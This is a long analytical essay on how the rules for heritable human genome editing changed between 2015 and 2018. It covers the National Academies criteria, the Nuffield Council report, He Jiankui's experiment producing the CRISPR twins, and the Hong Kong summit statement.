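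The committee asked for different amounts of advance public discussion depending on the use. For laboratory research and somatic treatment, it thought existing arrangements were enough. For enhancement, including somatic enhancement, it wanted "extensive and inclusive public participation" before any trial. For heritable editing of any kind, it wanted a reassessment of health and social benefits and risks, "with broad ongoing participation and input by the public", before anyone considered a trial. Nearly the same words appear in the ninth criterion as part of the framework for the trials themselves, so the public would have a say both before the first trial and during trials.

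The committee called public input a "necessary condition" for heritable editing, which is a different requirement from the broad societal consensus called for in 2015. Organizers could hold a thorough and open process, find most people opposed, and still satisfy the requirement for input. Under the 2015 condition, that opposition would have blocked heritable editing.

### Baylis's "about-face" and the other critics

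Within three days, Baylis published a blog post, *Human germline genome editing: An "impressive" sleight of hand?*, in which she wrote that the committee had dropped broad societal consensus "with nary a word". In a follow-up in *Nature Human Behaviour* that May, she called the change an "about-face" and complained that the academies had decided to "go it alone" when the state of the science gave them no reason to hurry.

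Her main objection was that the committee had itself decided whether to edit the germline and left the public to discuss only enhancement. She also doubted that society would accept the committee's reason for going ahead, that some parents want a healthy child genetically related to both of them. She could more easily imagine the world agreeing to edit people so that the species survived than agreeing to what she called "pandering to the desires of a very few". She added that she was not endorsing enhancement.

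Baylis was right about the missing consensus, as the committee's report confirms. Her account of the public's role was too harsh, because the committee did ask for public input before any trial of heritable editing, including trials to prevent disease. The press release may have encouraged her reading, since it mentions public discussion in advance only for enhancement. The committee also considered whether to proceed, spending a dozen pages on parents' rights, human dignity, disability, inequality, religious objections and the slippery slope before reaching its answer. The better complaint is that 22 experts answered a question that the 2015 committee had reserved for society.

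In her May article, Baylis also guessed at the reasons. One guess, which she took from the law professor Katherine Drabiak, was scientific prestige and a "highly lucrative commercial market", but Baylis gave no evidence that either had influenced the members. Her other guess was that most of them had not signed the 2015 statement and preferred to avoid the daunting work of seeking consensus. Charo, one of the two chairs, later said a global consensus was "simply impossible", which makes the second guess more believable, at least in her case.

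Twelve organizers wrote the 2015 statement. The academy presidents welcomed their call for further discussion but did not adopt the two conditions as policy. The word "about-face" therefore wrongly implies that the academies had once held the earlier position. Lowthorp and Darnovsky made the same assumption when they called the statement a commitment by the academies themselves. The change between 2015 and 2017 was mostly in the committee's membership, which is easy to miss because both documents came out under the academies' name.

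Lowthorp and Darnovsky were more concerned about the line between somatic and heritable editing. Anyone can tell which side of that line a procedure is on, but in their view the committee had replaced it with a line between therapy and enhancement, which the committee itself described as "not rigid or easily discernible in all cases". They also accused the committee of raising serious concerns only to dismiss them, citing its brief treatment of the Oviedo Convention. That example is unconvincing, since the committee correctly explained that the treaty binds only the countries that ratified it. Their objection to the therapy-enhancement line is much stronger, because two of the ten criteria depend on regulators being able to tell serious disease from everything else.

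Drabiak argued in her Hastings Center essay, *Engineering Consensus in the Development of Genome Editing Policy*, that the report had "effectively lifted" the voluntary moratorium of 2015. She compared the report with the academies' approval of trials of mitochondrial replacement, which came after scientists had warned the FDA in 2014 that they could not predict the technique's safety. She also pointed to countries such as Canada, Germany and France that prohibit heritable editing, some with prison sentences. In her view, those laws showed that many societies had already judged heritable editing unacceptable.

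The report did not make a trial possible, because Congress still kept the FDA from reviewing one and the committee itself thought the science wasn't ready. In that sense Drabiak overstated its effect. But a voluntary moratorium depends entirely on what respected scientists say is acceptable, and a respected committee had now described an acceptable trial without mentioning society's agreement. Kozubek, who had attended the 2015 summit, called this a "striking reversal". He also quoted the recommendation as saying that trials "should be permitted", leaving out the next word, "only".

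### The committee's answers

Committee members mostly defended the report against the charge of haste. Hynes told reporters, "We say proceed with all due caution, but we don't prohibit germline". Charo said heritable editing was "not ready now" but might be permissible to try under certain conditions. Jeffrey Kahn, a Johns Hopkins University bioethicist on the committee, thought the report was "more of a knock on the door" than an opening of it. Headlines also differed, with a yellow light in *Science* and a green one on the website Ars Technica.

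In a March editorial, *Evolving policy with science*, the two chairs, Charo and Hynes (2017), restated the conclusion, writing that strictly regulated trials "may eventually be permissible" for parents hoping to prevent serious disease in their children. This wording is softer than "should be permitted only" and closer to what the committee had argued in the body of its report. None of these statements explains why the consensus condition was dropped.

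In its summary, the National Academies committee admitted that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" and "serious disease" were "necessarily vague". It expected societies to interpret them differently according to their own history and culture, with input from their publics and regulators. Doctors and patients would then interpret them again in each case. The committee also suggested that opponents of heritable editing might accept the criteria in the belief that, properly applied, they would prevent every trial.

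Because the criteria can be read in different ways, they are easier to accept but less useful as a guide. Lovell-Badge's reading of the first criterion would allow editing for any couple who object to embryo testing, while a stricter reading would allow it only for the very few couples with no unaffected embryos. Supporters of both readings could accept the same list, and their disagreement would show only when a regulator had to decide a real application. Each side could then say that the other had agreed to its terms.

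Leaving interpretation to each society also changed whose agreement mattered. The 2015 committee had stressed that all nations share the human genome and had asked them to harmonize their rules. The 2017 committee also favored coordination, but it asked for respect for differing national policies under the heading of transnational cooperation. Hynes said every nation should ensure that clinical uses "reflect societal values". A country could do that without waiting for other countries, and its own regulator could decide when those values had been taken into account.

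The committee recognized that some countries might be able to enforce all ten criteria and others might not, so clinics and patients could go wherever the rules were weakest, as they already had for stem cell treatments and mitochondrial replacement. It thought the American rider made this problem worse. The FDA could not review any proposal, however careful, so the committee expected the work to move to other countries, "some regulated and others not".

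## The Nuffield Council's 2018 conclusion that heritable editing could be morally permissible

The 2017 American committee worried that some countries could not enforce its criteria. Britain probably could, since its regulator already licensed every fertility clinic and every laboratory working on human embryos. In July 2018 a working party of Britain's Nuffield Council published the next major report on heritable editing. It went further than the American committee by not restricting editing to serious disease. It also openly rejected the consensus condition and gave reasons, which the American committee had not done.

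### The Council and its working party

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is an independent advisory body in London. The Medical Research Council, the medical charity Wellcome and the Nuffield Foundation jointly fund it, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Heritable genome editing*. It has no legal powers, but politicians consider its advice. Its 2012 report on mitochondrial replacement was part of the discussion that preceded Parliament's 2015 vote to allow the technique.

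A group of eight people produced the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' July 2018 report, *Genome editing and human reproduction*. Karen Yeung, a law professor who studies how governments regulate new technologies, chaired the group. Four members were geneticists, embryologists or cell biologists, and the other four worked in law or ethics, including Jackie Leach Scully, who specialized in disability and bioethics. Scientists made up a smaller share of this group than of the 2015 summit's organizing committee.

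The group met ten times between October 2016 and June 2018. It questioned experts in reproductive genetics, genomics and bioethics, and commissioned reviews of international law and of Chinese regulation. It also interviewed six people about the likely social effects, including disability advocates and a genetic counselor. Its call for evidence drew 14 replies.

The working party also posted a questionnaire for the public online. *UK's Nuffield Council Releases Report on Human Genome Editing*, published in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Biopolitical Times*, described this consultation as "heavily criticized". One complaint was that the questions focused on the interests of individuals and neglected society. The working party acknowledged this focus but said it had wanted "individual responses, not individualistic ones". It had also asked respondents what would justify limiting other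 people's choices. The draft's eleven outside reviewers included Françoise Baylis and Benjamin Hurlbut, both critics of the academies' approach.

### Two principles

The working party began with a couple who know they may pass on a genetic condition and want a child related to both of them. It observed that societies give this wish great weight, and concluded that couples have a strong claim to pursue it without interference, though it did not argue that the wish is good in itself. The two principles limit that claim.

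The first is the welfare of the future person. A clinic should use an edited embryo only if the method and purpose of the editing are "intended to secure the welfare of" the person who may be born, and are consistent with that person's welfare. Loving parents who choose a dangerous method would fail this test, and so would parents who use a safe method to burden a child with their own ambitions.

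This principle is a compromise between two positions in philosophy. The first is that a child whose life is worth living cannot complain about an edit, because without it a different child, or none, would have been born. The working party thought this required too little of parents. The second, which the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu calls procreative beneficence, is that parents should do all they can to maximize their children's welfare. The working party thought this required too much, because nobody can reliably predict which traits will make a life go better, and a child chosen for certain traits may feel pressure to live up to them.

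The compromise affects how much risk is acceptable. A doctor treating a sick patient can compare the risk of treatment with the risk of the disease, but a couple considering an edited embryo can always avoid clinical risk to a child by not having one. If the child's interests came before everything else, any risk might rule out editing. The working party also gave weight to the parents' interests, so it could accept some risk, but it did not say how much.

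The second principle is social justice and solidarity. Editing should be allowed only where nobody can reasonably expect it to "produce or exacerbate social division" or the "unmitigated marginalisation or disadvantage" of groups. The principle addresses harm that no single couple causes. The working party's main example was prenatal screening for Down's syndrome. Critics of screening object that once testing is routine, parents feel pressure to test and to end a pregnancy, although people with the syndrome can now have a high quality of life. They don't usually blame parents who do either. Editing could create similar expectations. If a disease became rarer, research into it might also get less money. If only rich people could afford editing, it would add to their existing advantages.

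The word "unmitigated" in the full text permits some disadvantage as long as a government does something about it. In its one-page summary (2018), the Nuffield Council leaves the word out and says that editing should not be expected to increase disadvantage at all, a condition that a regulator would find much harder to satisfy.

The working party then considered whether any objection ruled out editing altogether. Some writers argue that altering the human genome threatens human dignity or the basis of human rights. The working party replied that genomes vary and keep changing, so there is no single "human genome" to protect, and that people's rights do not depend on their DNA. It recommended an international declaration that people with edited genomes have full human rights, in case anyone concluded otherwise.

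The working party concluded that heritable editing could be morally permissible in some circumstances, because no absolute objection remained and some couples could plausibly satisfy both principles. It added that those circumstances did not exist in 2018 and might never arise.

The working party went beyond this fairly modest conclusion, writing that because no objection was absolute, there were "moral reasons to continue with the present lines of research". But an act can be permissible without anyone having a reason to pursue it. The reason has to come from the couples' claim to a genetically related child. Readers who think that claim weak, as Baylis does, can therefore accept that no absolute objection exists and still see no case for continuing.

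### Why serious disease is not the limit

The 2017 committee allowed editing only to prevent a serious disease or condition. The Nuffield working party thought this limit could not be maintained. An edit might, for example, give a child resistance to a serious infection common where the family lives. The child would not be ill, so the edit would not be a treatment in the usual sense, but few people would class it with making someone taller. Prevention falls between therapy and enhancement, and the boundary can move as medicine and living conditions change.

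The working party also thought "therapy" was the wrong word for embryo editing, because therapy changes the condition of someone who already exists, whereas a couple who edit an embryo are deciding what sort of person will exist. It saw no reason to treat genes as a special case, since parents also shape their children through schooling, training and moral upbringing. It understood welfare as doing well in life, which is broader than being healthy. It therefore found no reason in principle to rule out every preference unrelated to disease as inconsistent with a child's welfare.

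The difference from the American report is smaller in practice than in theory. Few complex traits respond reliably to any edit researchers know how to make, so the working party found it "hard to foresee acceptable uses" beyond avoiding inherited disease or reducing disease risk. But it left more open for later than the 2017 committee, which wanted only versions of a gene already common in healthy people. The working party was prepared to consider versions no human has ever carried, if the experiment was not reckless and met the other requirements.

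I don't think either approach is clearly better at restraining clinics. Under the American list, a regulator could reject an edit for height without further argument. Under the Nuffield principles, it would have to explain how the edit would harm the child or other people. Requiring that explanation is a more honest way to treat unclear cases, but it gives a determined applicant more grounds for argument.

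### What has to happen before the law changes

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it illegal to create or use human embryos outside the body without a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The HFEA can license the editing of embryos for research, within the 14-day limit. It cannot license a clinic to transfer an edited embryo to a woman, because the act allows clinics to transfer only "permitted" embryos, which cannot have edited DNA.

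Ministers can widen that definition by regulations that both houses of Parliament approve, as they did for mitochondrial replacement, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. For any other purpose, Parliament would have to amend the act. The working party noted that doing so could reopen the argument over abortion, so it wanted public discussion of editing to begin well before any review of the law.

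The working party also found a possible gap in the licensing rules. A doctor could remove a man's sperm-forming cells, edit them and return them to his testes. If he then conceived a child through sex, nobody would have handled sperm, eggs or embryos in a way that needs a license. The working party asked the health secretary to consider closing the gap, though it thought the procedure far-fetched and noted that licensing such sperm might make it illegal for the man to have sex.

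The main recommendations form a sequence:

1. Before any move to amend the law, there should be "sufficient opportunity for a broad and inclusive societal debate".
2. Researchers should study the safety of editing. They should also study its effects on welfare, for instance by following people born after embryo testing.
3. Before permitting editing, the government should assess and reduce the likely harm to people whom it might expose to stigma or discrimination, after consulting them openly.
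4. The law should provide for monitoring, for a moratorium if problems appear, and for permission to expire unless a vote renews it.
5. The HFEA should license editing only after assessing the risks, at first case by case, and only within supervised studies that follow the families.

The fourth item has no equivalent among the 2017 criteria. It reverses the default in the United States, where Congress has to renew the budget rider every year to keep editing out of clinics. Under the Nuffield proposal, editing would end if lawmakers did nothing. The proposal also partly addresses the difficulty of judging social effects in advance, since a wrong forecast would not commit the country indefinitely, though ending the practice would not help children already born.

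The working party was less strict about safety than the 2015 organizing committee. It accepted an HFEA expert panel's view that research cannot answer every question beforehand, and wrote that whether a technique is "safe enough" is a matter of judgment that experts alone cannot settle.

### Debate in place of consensus

The working party quoted the 2015 consensus condition and said it was recommending debate instead. It reasoned that a consensus is unlikely, as it was for IVF, and that a country can still have good reason to legislate without one. It also pointed out that doing nothing is a choice with consequences.

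In the Nuffield Council's report, "broad" meant that the discussion should start from a problem, such as inherited disease, and compare every response to it, rather than start from the technology. "Inclusive" meant hearing people whom editing might harm indirectly and finding some way to represent future generations. "Societal" meant everyone living under a country's laws. Other countries would not get a veto, although the working party wanted international talks and supported the idea of a global observatory.

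| | Consensus condition, 2015 | Debate as a step, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | Broad agreement on the proposed use | Enough opportunity to discuss it |
| If most people stay opposed | Editing remains irresponsible | Parliament could still allow it |
| Whose views count | Left unclear | Everyone under the country's laws |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Parliament, then the HFEA |
| How approval ends | Regular review, with no procedure | It expires without a renewing vote |

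The working party intended the debate to matter, and found it "hard to imagine that genome editing could proceed without widespread societal support". But this was a prediction, not a requirement. The working party stated that the decision should be made by a lawful authority bound by human rights, and not determined by the outcome of debate. The HFEA might even have to disregard a clear public preference if following it would violate someone's rights.

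Two British failures influenced this view. The working party concluded from the government-sponsored public debate on genetically modified organisms in the early 2000s that explaining the science does not produce agreement. It concluded from the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union that a vote can expose divisions without giving people a way to work through them.

This approach avoids the problem of certifying a consensus, because Parliament decides and everyone can see when it has done so. However, opponents lose the power to block. The requirement for debate is also easy to satisfy on paper, because the working party did not say how much would be sufficient. A government could hold a series of meetings, hear mostly objections and introduce a bill anyway. In her 2019 essay for the National Academies' magazine, Baylis wanted to go beyond educating and engaging the public to "empowerment",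 which debate of the Nuffield kind does not provide, although it lets people influence a decision.

The working party proposed a permanent commission, independent of the government and the HFEA, to promote debate and watch for social harm. The commission would not rule on whether the public had agreed. It was modelled on the Human Genetics Commission, which had consulted a panel of 100 people affected by genetic conditions before closing in 2012. The working party expected little enthusiasm for the idea.

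### "Green light" and the critics

Press coverage gave the conditions less attention. A news story reposted by the campaign site GMWatch said that babies with altered DNA had received a "cautious green light". BioEdge summarized the conclusion as permissible "provided, of course, that it is safe", which omits social justice, public debate and the existing ban. Williams reported more accurately in *The Scientist* that the Council had not recommended an immediate change in the law.

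Two weeks later Hugh Whittall, the Council's director, disputed the "green light" reading in *Genome Editing and Human Reproduction*, an article with the same main title as the report. Yeung and Mills made a similar complaint in *As genome editing moves from the lab into the clinic*, writing that "designer babies" headlines did not do justice to a "much more nuanced discussion".

They were right about the law, but the headlines had some basis. Yeung had told reporters that there was "no reason to rule it out in principle", and the press release from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2018) mentioned "good reasons for allowing some parental preferences to be met". The Council declined to limit editing to disease, so it should have expected questions about other uses.

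In *Genetically modifying future children isn't just wrong* (The Guardian, 2018), Marcy Darnovsky accused the Council of endorsing the engineering of future children's traits. She argued that it was defying a wide agreement, visible in national laws, a European treaty and opinion surveys, that heritable changes should remain off-limits. The laws support her better than the surveys do, although Britain never signed the treaty and the working party found nothing in international law that would stop Britain from allowing heritable editing. Survey respondents oppose enhancement much more firmly than treatment, so the surveys are a better argument against the Council's refusal to limit editing to preventing disease than against heritable editing as a whole.

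The ethicist Donna Dickenson, who had given evidence for the Council's earlier report on genome editing, doubted that the benefits outweighed the risks. Dickenson (2018) also described the new report as an implicit endorsement. The working party could agree with her about the risks in 2018, since it wanted no clinical use until research had been done. They differed about whether approval still counts as encouragement when nobody can yet meet its condition. It probably does to some extent, because a respected ethics body had now assured funders and researchers that the goal was acceptable. Wellcome, which helps fund the Council, welcomed the report in comments to the Science Media Centre and promised to keep supporting research into the scientific and social questions.

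Other critics thought the Council too timid. Gyngell, Bowman-Smart and Savulescu (2019), in *Moral reasons to edit the human genome*, supported its general approach but argued that many uses of editing would be moral imperatives, not merely permissible. It does seem odd to call a safe edit only acceptable if it could spare a child a terrible disease. The working party's worry about predicting welfare has less force in such cases, because few people doubt that a terrible disease makes a life worse. It has much more force against a general duty to improve children. A duty would also put pressure on couples who would rather not edit, the kind of pressure the justice principle is meant to prevent.

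### Since 2018

The Council kept to its position when news of the first gene-edited babies broke on 26 November 2018. *Nuffield Council statement on reports of gene-edited babies born in China* (2018) called the reports "deeply concerning" if true. It repeated that editing could be permissible in some circumstances and again asked for safety research, public debate and proper governance.

In October 2020, after an international commission published a mainly scientific report on how heritable editing might reach patients, Scully, who had helped write the 2018 report, returned to the subject on the Council's behalf. In *Heritable human genome editing*, Scully (2020) approved of the commission's decision to leave the social questions for separate treatment. She thought they needed more than "a couple of chapters tucked in at the end of a report". She discussed how to make "societal dialogue"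 meaningful, a question that was still open two years after the Council had asked for a debate "without delay". The Council also published a report in 2024 on embryo models, structures that researchers grow from stem cells, but the 2018 report remains its main statement on heritable editing.

Britain has not set up the commission that the working party proposed. The 2022 citizens' jury was a start, but one small panel falls far short of a broad societal debate. The law has not changed since 2018.

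## He Jiankui's claim to have met published criteria

In April 2018, before the Nuffield working party had finished its report, He Jiankui told some of his business associates that a woman was pregnant with embryos he had edited. He was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and had used CRISPR-Cas9 on embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. That October, the woman gave birth to twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana.

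According to Cohen's (2019) investigation for *Science*, *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, He Jiankui planned to publish a paper and go public a month or two after the second international summit in Hong Kong. But on 26 November, the day before the summit opened, a reporter found descriptions of the project that He had posted in a Chinese trial registry. He Jiankui then let the Associated Press reveal the births and released videos defending the experiment. The summit's organizing committee had invited him before it knew about the births. On the evening of 26 November, he told several of its members that he had met the published criteria, but in its closing statement the committee called the procedure irresponsible.

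### The American report in the ethics application

On 7 March 2017, three weeks after the National Academies committee published its ten criteria, He applied for ethics approval to a private hospital in Shenzhen. He told the reviewers that the American academies had "for the first time" approved the idea of editing human embryos to treat serious disease, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*

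That was a half-truth. The committee had accepted the idea in principle, but only under conditions that nobody could yet meet.

The report probably did not give He the idea. According to Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) in *Making sense of it all*, the provincial authorities who investigated him concluded that he had organized his team in June 2016, eight months before the report came out. But the report gave him a respected name to cite to anyone who asked whether such an experiment was acceptable.

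It is doubtful whether a real ethics committee ever considered the argument. The application carries seven signatures, but the hospital later denied that its committee had met to discuss the project and suspected that the signatures were forged. The investigators concluded that He had used forged ethics papers. Even a genuine approval would have been suspect, because the committee's chair had once been a director of He's gene-sequencing company.

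He described the project to the couples as medical protection for their children. The consent form called it "an AIDS vaccine development project", according to Popular Science's *The gene-edited Chinese twins represent a multi-generational ethical quandary*, and suggested that it might produce a baby "naturally immunized against AIDS". Chen and colleagues found that the form mentioned the risk of edits in the wrong place but did not explain what such edits could do to a child. He also did not tell the couples that washing the sperm before IVF, which his team was already doing, would prevent the father's HIV from reaching the child.

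In early 2017, after a meeting in California on the ethics of gene editing, He Jiankui wrote on his blog that creating gene-edited people before scientists had resolved the safety issues would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". This is close to the 2015 safety condition, so he was aware of the concern only weeks before he applied to the hospital.

In January 2018 He Jiankui visited Matthew Porteus, a Stanford pediatrician who had helped write the 2017 report, and said that an ethics panel had approved his plans. Porteus spent more than half an hour telling him that he was failing the report's criteria because the project had no medical justification and he had not discussed it publicly. He went ahead, and by April the woman was pregnant.

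### Five principles of his own

As the news broke, *The CRISPR Journal* published a paper in which He and his colleagues proposed five ethical principles for what they called gene surgery in embryos. Christian (2022), in *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, summarizes them:

1. Mercy for families affected by inherited disease.
2. Use only against serious disease.
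3. Respect for the child's autonomy.
4. Rejection of the idea that genes determine a person's life.
5. Equal access.

He's group wrote in its second principle that gene surgery was permissible only when "a serious medical need" outweighed its risks, as quoted in The Hastings Center's *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure, Part 3*. His experiment did not meet that standard, because the twins had no disease and sperm washing had already dealt with their father's HIV.

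The five principles are also easier to satisfy than the 2017 criteria. They mostly concern a researcher's motives and attitudes, which he can vouch for himself. None requires independent review, openness about a trial, or agreement from anyone outside the clinic. The paper encouraged scientists to help the public make informed decisions about gene surgery, but He had made this decision months earlier.

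The journal's editors rushed the paper through peer review because they found it an unusual viewpoint from a Chinese team, then later retracted it. Futurism's *Take it Back* reports that their chief editor, Rodolphe Barrangou, explained that the authors "intentionally hid" their clinical research and the births. The editors objected to the concealment and left open whether the paper's principles were sound.

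### His answers in Hong Kong

On the evening of 26 November, several of the summit's organizers had dinner with He. R. Alta Charo, who had co-chaired the 2017 committee, asked whether he understood the importance of the principles in its report and in the Nuffield Council's. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he answered. Charo told Cohen that the reply "kind of rocked me back".

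The Nuffield report cannot have guided his decision, because it came out in July 2018, when the woman was already months pregnant. Charo's choice of documents is also striking, because both committees had replaced the 2015 demand for societal consensus with public input or debate.

Two days later He spoke to the summit. According to *Human embryo editing*, an unofficial transcript of the session, he confirmed that the father's treatment had reduced his HIV to undetectable levels, that the mother did not have the virus, and that his team had washed the sperm. A questioner asked what unmet medical need the girls had, given these facts. He replied that the protection was "not just for this case, but for millions of children", and described a village where 30 percent of people were infected. His answer shifted from the girls to other children, whose need cannot justify putting two embryos at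 risk when those embryos did not share it.

When asked why he had worked in secret, He Jiankui mentioned talks he had given at scientific meetings in the United States and Asia and his consultations with American experts. But he had not told those audiences about the trial. At Cold Spring Harbor in July 2017, a month after the first couples heard the consent form explained, he urged colleagues to move slowly, saying that one failure could kill the field.

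He also defended the consent process, saying that four people had reviewed the form and that he had gone through it line by line with the couples for an hour and ten minutes. Having the lead scientist do this is poor practice, since patients may find it hard to refuse him. He said the couples received no money. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* puts the value of the IVF, care and daily allowances on offer at about $40,000, and a couple who wanted a child might not have seen much difference between this and payment.

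### The ten criteria applied to the twins

The verdicts in this table rest on what He presented in Hong Kong and on what investigators and other scientists later established.

| Criterion from 2017 | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reasonable alternatives | Failed | Sperm washing prevents transmission from the father, and the children could later avoid HIV by ordinary precautions |
| Only to prevent a serious disease or condition | Arguable | HIV infection is serious, but the embryos did not have it |
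| Only genes that cause the disease or strongly predispose people to it | Failed | A virus causes AIDS, and the working CCR5 gene is the normal version |
| Only changes to common versions that go with ordinary health | Failed | Neither twin received the natural protective variant, which is very rare in China anyway |
| Credible data on risks and benefits | Failed | The animal tests were superficial, and one embryo kept a working copy of the gene |
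| Rigorous oversight during the trial | Failed | Investigators found forged ethics papers, and He said his university did not know |
| Follow-up over several generations | Arguable | He promised to monitor the twins for 18 years but described no plan for their descendants |
| As much transparency as privacy allows | Failed | He kept the trial secret and registered it only after the births |
| Continued reassessment with broad public input | Failed | He sought no public input before starting |
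| Reliable ways to prevent other uses | Failed | No regulator supervised him, and he was discussing a commercial clinic |

He met none of the ten, and two are arguable.

The entry on serious disease is arguable because the committee wrote of preventing a disease, and making a child resistant to HIV could count. Christian classes the edit as enhancement instead, since lacking a rare protective variant is not an illness. He Jiankui's claim fails on the next criterion. He could argue that a working CCR5 gene predisposes a person to HIV, but almost everyone in China has one, so that reading would open embryo editing to nearly the whole population.

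He's work most clearly failed the fourth criterion. The natural variant, which mostly occurs in people of European descent, lacks 32 letters of the gene. Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, found from He's slides that Lulu had one unaltered copy and one missing 15 letters. Both of Nana's copies were altered, but neither matched the natural variant. He apparently never tried to copy that variant. He cut the gene and let the cells rejoin the ends, which left the result to chance. Nobody had tested whether the new versions would block HIV or what else they might do. Even the natural variant does not stop every strain of HIV, and the working gene helps the body resist West Nile virus and influenza.

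He could point to experiments in mice, monkeys and human embryos as evidence about risk, and the committee had set no minimum number of experiments. Wang and Yang thought the work was poor. For example, He relied on images of four tissues and two simple behavior tests to show that losing the gene was harmless in mice.

His test results for Lulu's embryo were a stronger reason to stop. He told the summit that he had explained the results to the parents and that they chose to transfer both embryos. Lulu therefore bore the risks of editing with little prospect of the benefit.

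Half of the failures in the table concern the medical case for the edit, and genuine signatures would not have changed them. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the few scientists to defend parts of the experiment, complained that people were bullying He for not doing the paperwork right, but that complaint does not address these failures.

China also lacked the regulatory framework that the committee had required before any trial. In *Gene-edited babies* (2018), the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences listed four sets of rules and guidelines that He had violated, though the 2003 principles that expressly ruled out implanting an edited embryo were not legally binding. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court found He and two colleagues guilty of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan.

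### The two conditions of 2015

He Jiankui's work also fails the shorter 2015 test. The safety condition required weighing risks, benefits and alternatives, and He had an effective alternative in his own laboratory. He had also said that the safety issues were unresolved. The work did not meet the separate requirement for regulatory oversight either, for the reasons given in the table.

The consensus condition applied to "the proposed application", which here was disabling a healthy gene to make a child resistant to an avoidable infection. No country had legalized this, no citizens' panel had considered it, and the Chinese authorities had ruled out any pregnancy with an edited embryo. In *CRISPR'd Babies*, the law professor Greely (2019) counts the breach of "a strong global consensus" against heritable editing among the affair's faults. He Jiankui could therefore hardly claim a consensus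 in favor.

David Baltimore chaired the organizing committee in Hong Kong, as he had in Washington. Speaking for himself right after He's talk, Baltimore told the audience that the conditions in the 2015 statement remained unmet and that proceeding was still irresponsible. According to the transcript, he said the consensus had to be "universal", but the 2015 statement required only "broad" consensus, which He also lacked.

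He Jiankui claimed public support at the end of the session, saying surveys had indicated that most people favored editing for treatment, "including HIV prevention". He mentioned the United States and a Chinese study. One later survey did find more than 60 percent support in China for therapeutic editing, but only of adults and children. The American polls available when he applied to the hospital in March 2017 showed much less support. A 2016 poll had found that most people opposed legalizing the editing of unborn babies, even to prevent disease.

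He also told the audience that it was "up to society to decide what to do next". The 2015 committee had wanted society to decide before anyone started a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

### Misuse or invitation

Members of the 2017 committee thought He had misused sound criteria. Richard Hynes, its other co-chair, said that He "broke all the rules", according to *For rules on creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from edited embryos* (2019), a STAT article by Sharon Begley reprinted by the Spastic Paraplegia Foundation. The table supports Hynes. Charo asked Cohen whether anyone could believe that a moratorium would have stopped He. The record supports Charo's doubt, since He had already disregarded Chinese rules and Porteus's advice. Jennifer Doudna went further, thinking that heritable editing had become inevitable in 2015, when researchers first used CRISPR on human embryos.

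Others thought the committee had invited the claim. Benjamin Hurlbut, the Arizona State historian who had reviewed the report in draft, argued that scientific leaders had failed to draw a clear enough red line. Hurlbut thought they blamed a rogue scientist because it spared them from examining their own part. *Are scientists’ reactions to ‘CRISPR babies’ about ethics or self-governance?* (Frahm and Doezema, 2019) argued that scientists alone should not define the ethics of editing human life. Sharon Terry, a committee member, told Begley that the committee had avoided a moratorium because it feared nobody would ever lift it.

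Some insiders conceded part of this criticism. Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, said that "we can't leave things as they were in 2017", and Robin Lovell-Badge recalled that, before the scandal, members had discussed writing more detailed guidelines. Begley named "reliable oversight", "serious disease" and "reasonable alternatives" as terms a rogue scientist could use to justify their work.

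Vague wording explains only part of this case. Sperm washing is a reasonable alternative under any definition, and a secret pregnancy is not transparent under any reading of the word. The bigger weakness was that He himself judged whether he had met the criteria. The committee had assumed a regulator would apply them, but a researcher who avoided regulators could still tell colleagues that he had met them.

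Cohen reports that about five dozen people outside the study knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, discouraged the project and then urged him to go through the proper ethical and regulatory processes. He Jiankui could answer such advice with an approval form. Few of the five dozen had the documents and data needed to check the form or the other criteria, but any of them could have said at once that society had not agreed to the experiment.

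The best argument for the consensus condition in this case is that a researcher can commission his own ethics papers and run his own safety tests, but he cannot privately produce a public agreement. The argument has limits, because He Jiankui tried to use surveys as a substitute and it was nobody's job to tell him that they did not count. The condition also failed to make anyone speak up. Chen and colleagues argue that scientists who knew about the project had a professional duty to report it, and that their silence made them complicit to some degree.

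In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge admit that the 2015 statement did not stop He Jiankui, but say it was a "guidepost" that helped the organizers respond when the news reached them in Hong Kong.

In January 2019 He wrote to William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist (and Benjamin's father) who had tried to dissuade him. He admitted that he had moved too quickly, "without the necessary open dialog with regulators, the scientific community, and the public".

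## The 2018 Hong Kong statement and the translational pathway

The organizers of the Hong Kong summit wrote their closing statement the same week that He Jiankui's experiment became public. They called the experiment irresponsible and said that any clinical use of germline editing remained so "at this time". They also proposed a "translational pathway", the ordered steps and standards for taking a laboratory technique to trials in patients.

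David Baltimore chaired the 14-member organizing committee. George Daley, Jennifer Doudna, Robin Lovell-Badge and Duanqing Pei had signed the 2015 statement with him. Lovell-Badge and Pei had also helped write the 2017 National Academies report, as had three of the new members, R. Alta Charo, Jennifer Merchant and Matthew Porteus. Françoise Baylis and Eric Lander, who had both argued in print that society must consent to heritable editing, were no longer on the committee.

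### What the committee left out

In the statement, which the National Academies published, the committee began by recalling that its predecessor had thought it irresponsible to proceed with heritable editing "at that time". The 2015 text had called it irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions held, and the 2018 committee mentioned neither condition. The change matters because a condition can stay unmet for decades, while "at that time" describes only December 2015.

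The committee kept the substance of the safety condition. It discussed mosaicism, harm to descendants and side effects that could vary from person to person, and judged the risks still too great for trials. It wrote that heritable editing "could become acceptable in the future" if researchers addressed those risks and met further criteria: strict independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternatives, a plan for long-term follow-up, and "attention to societal effects".

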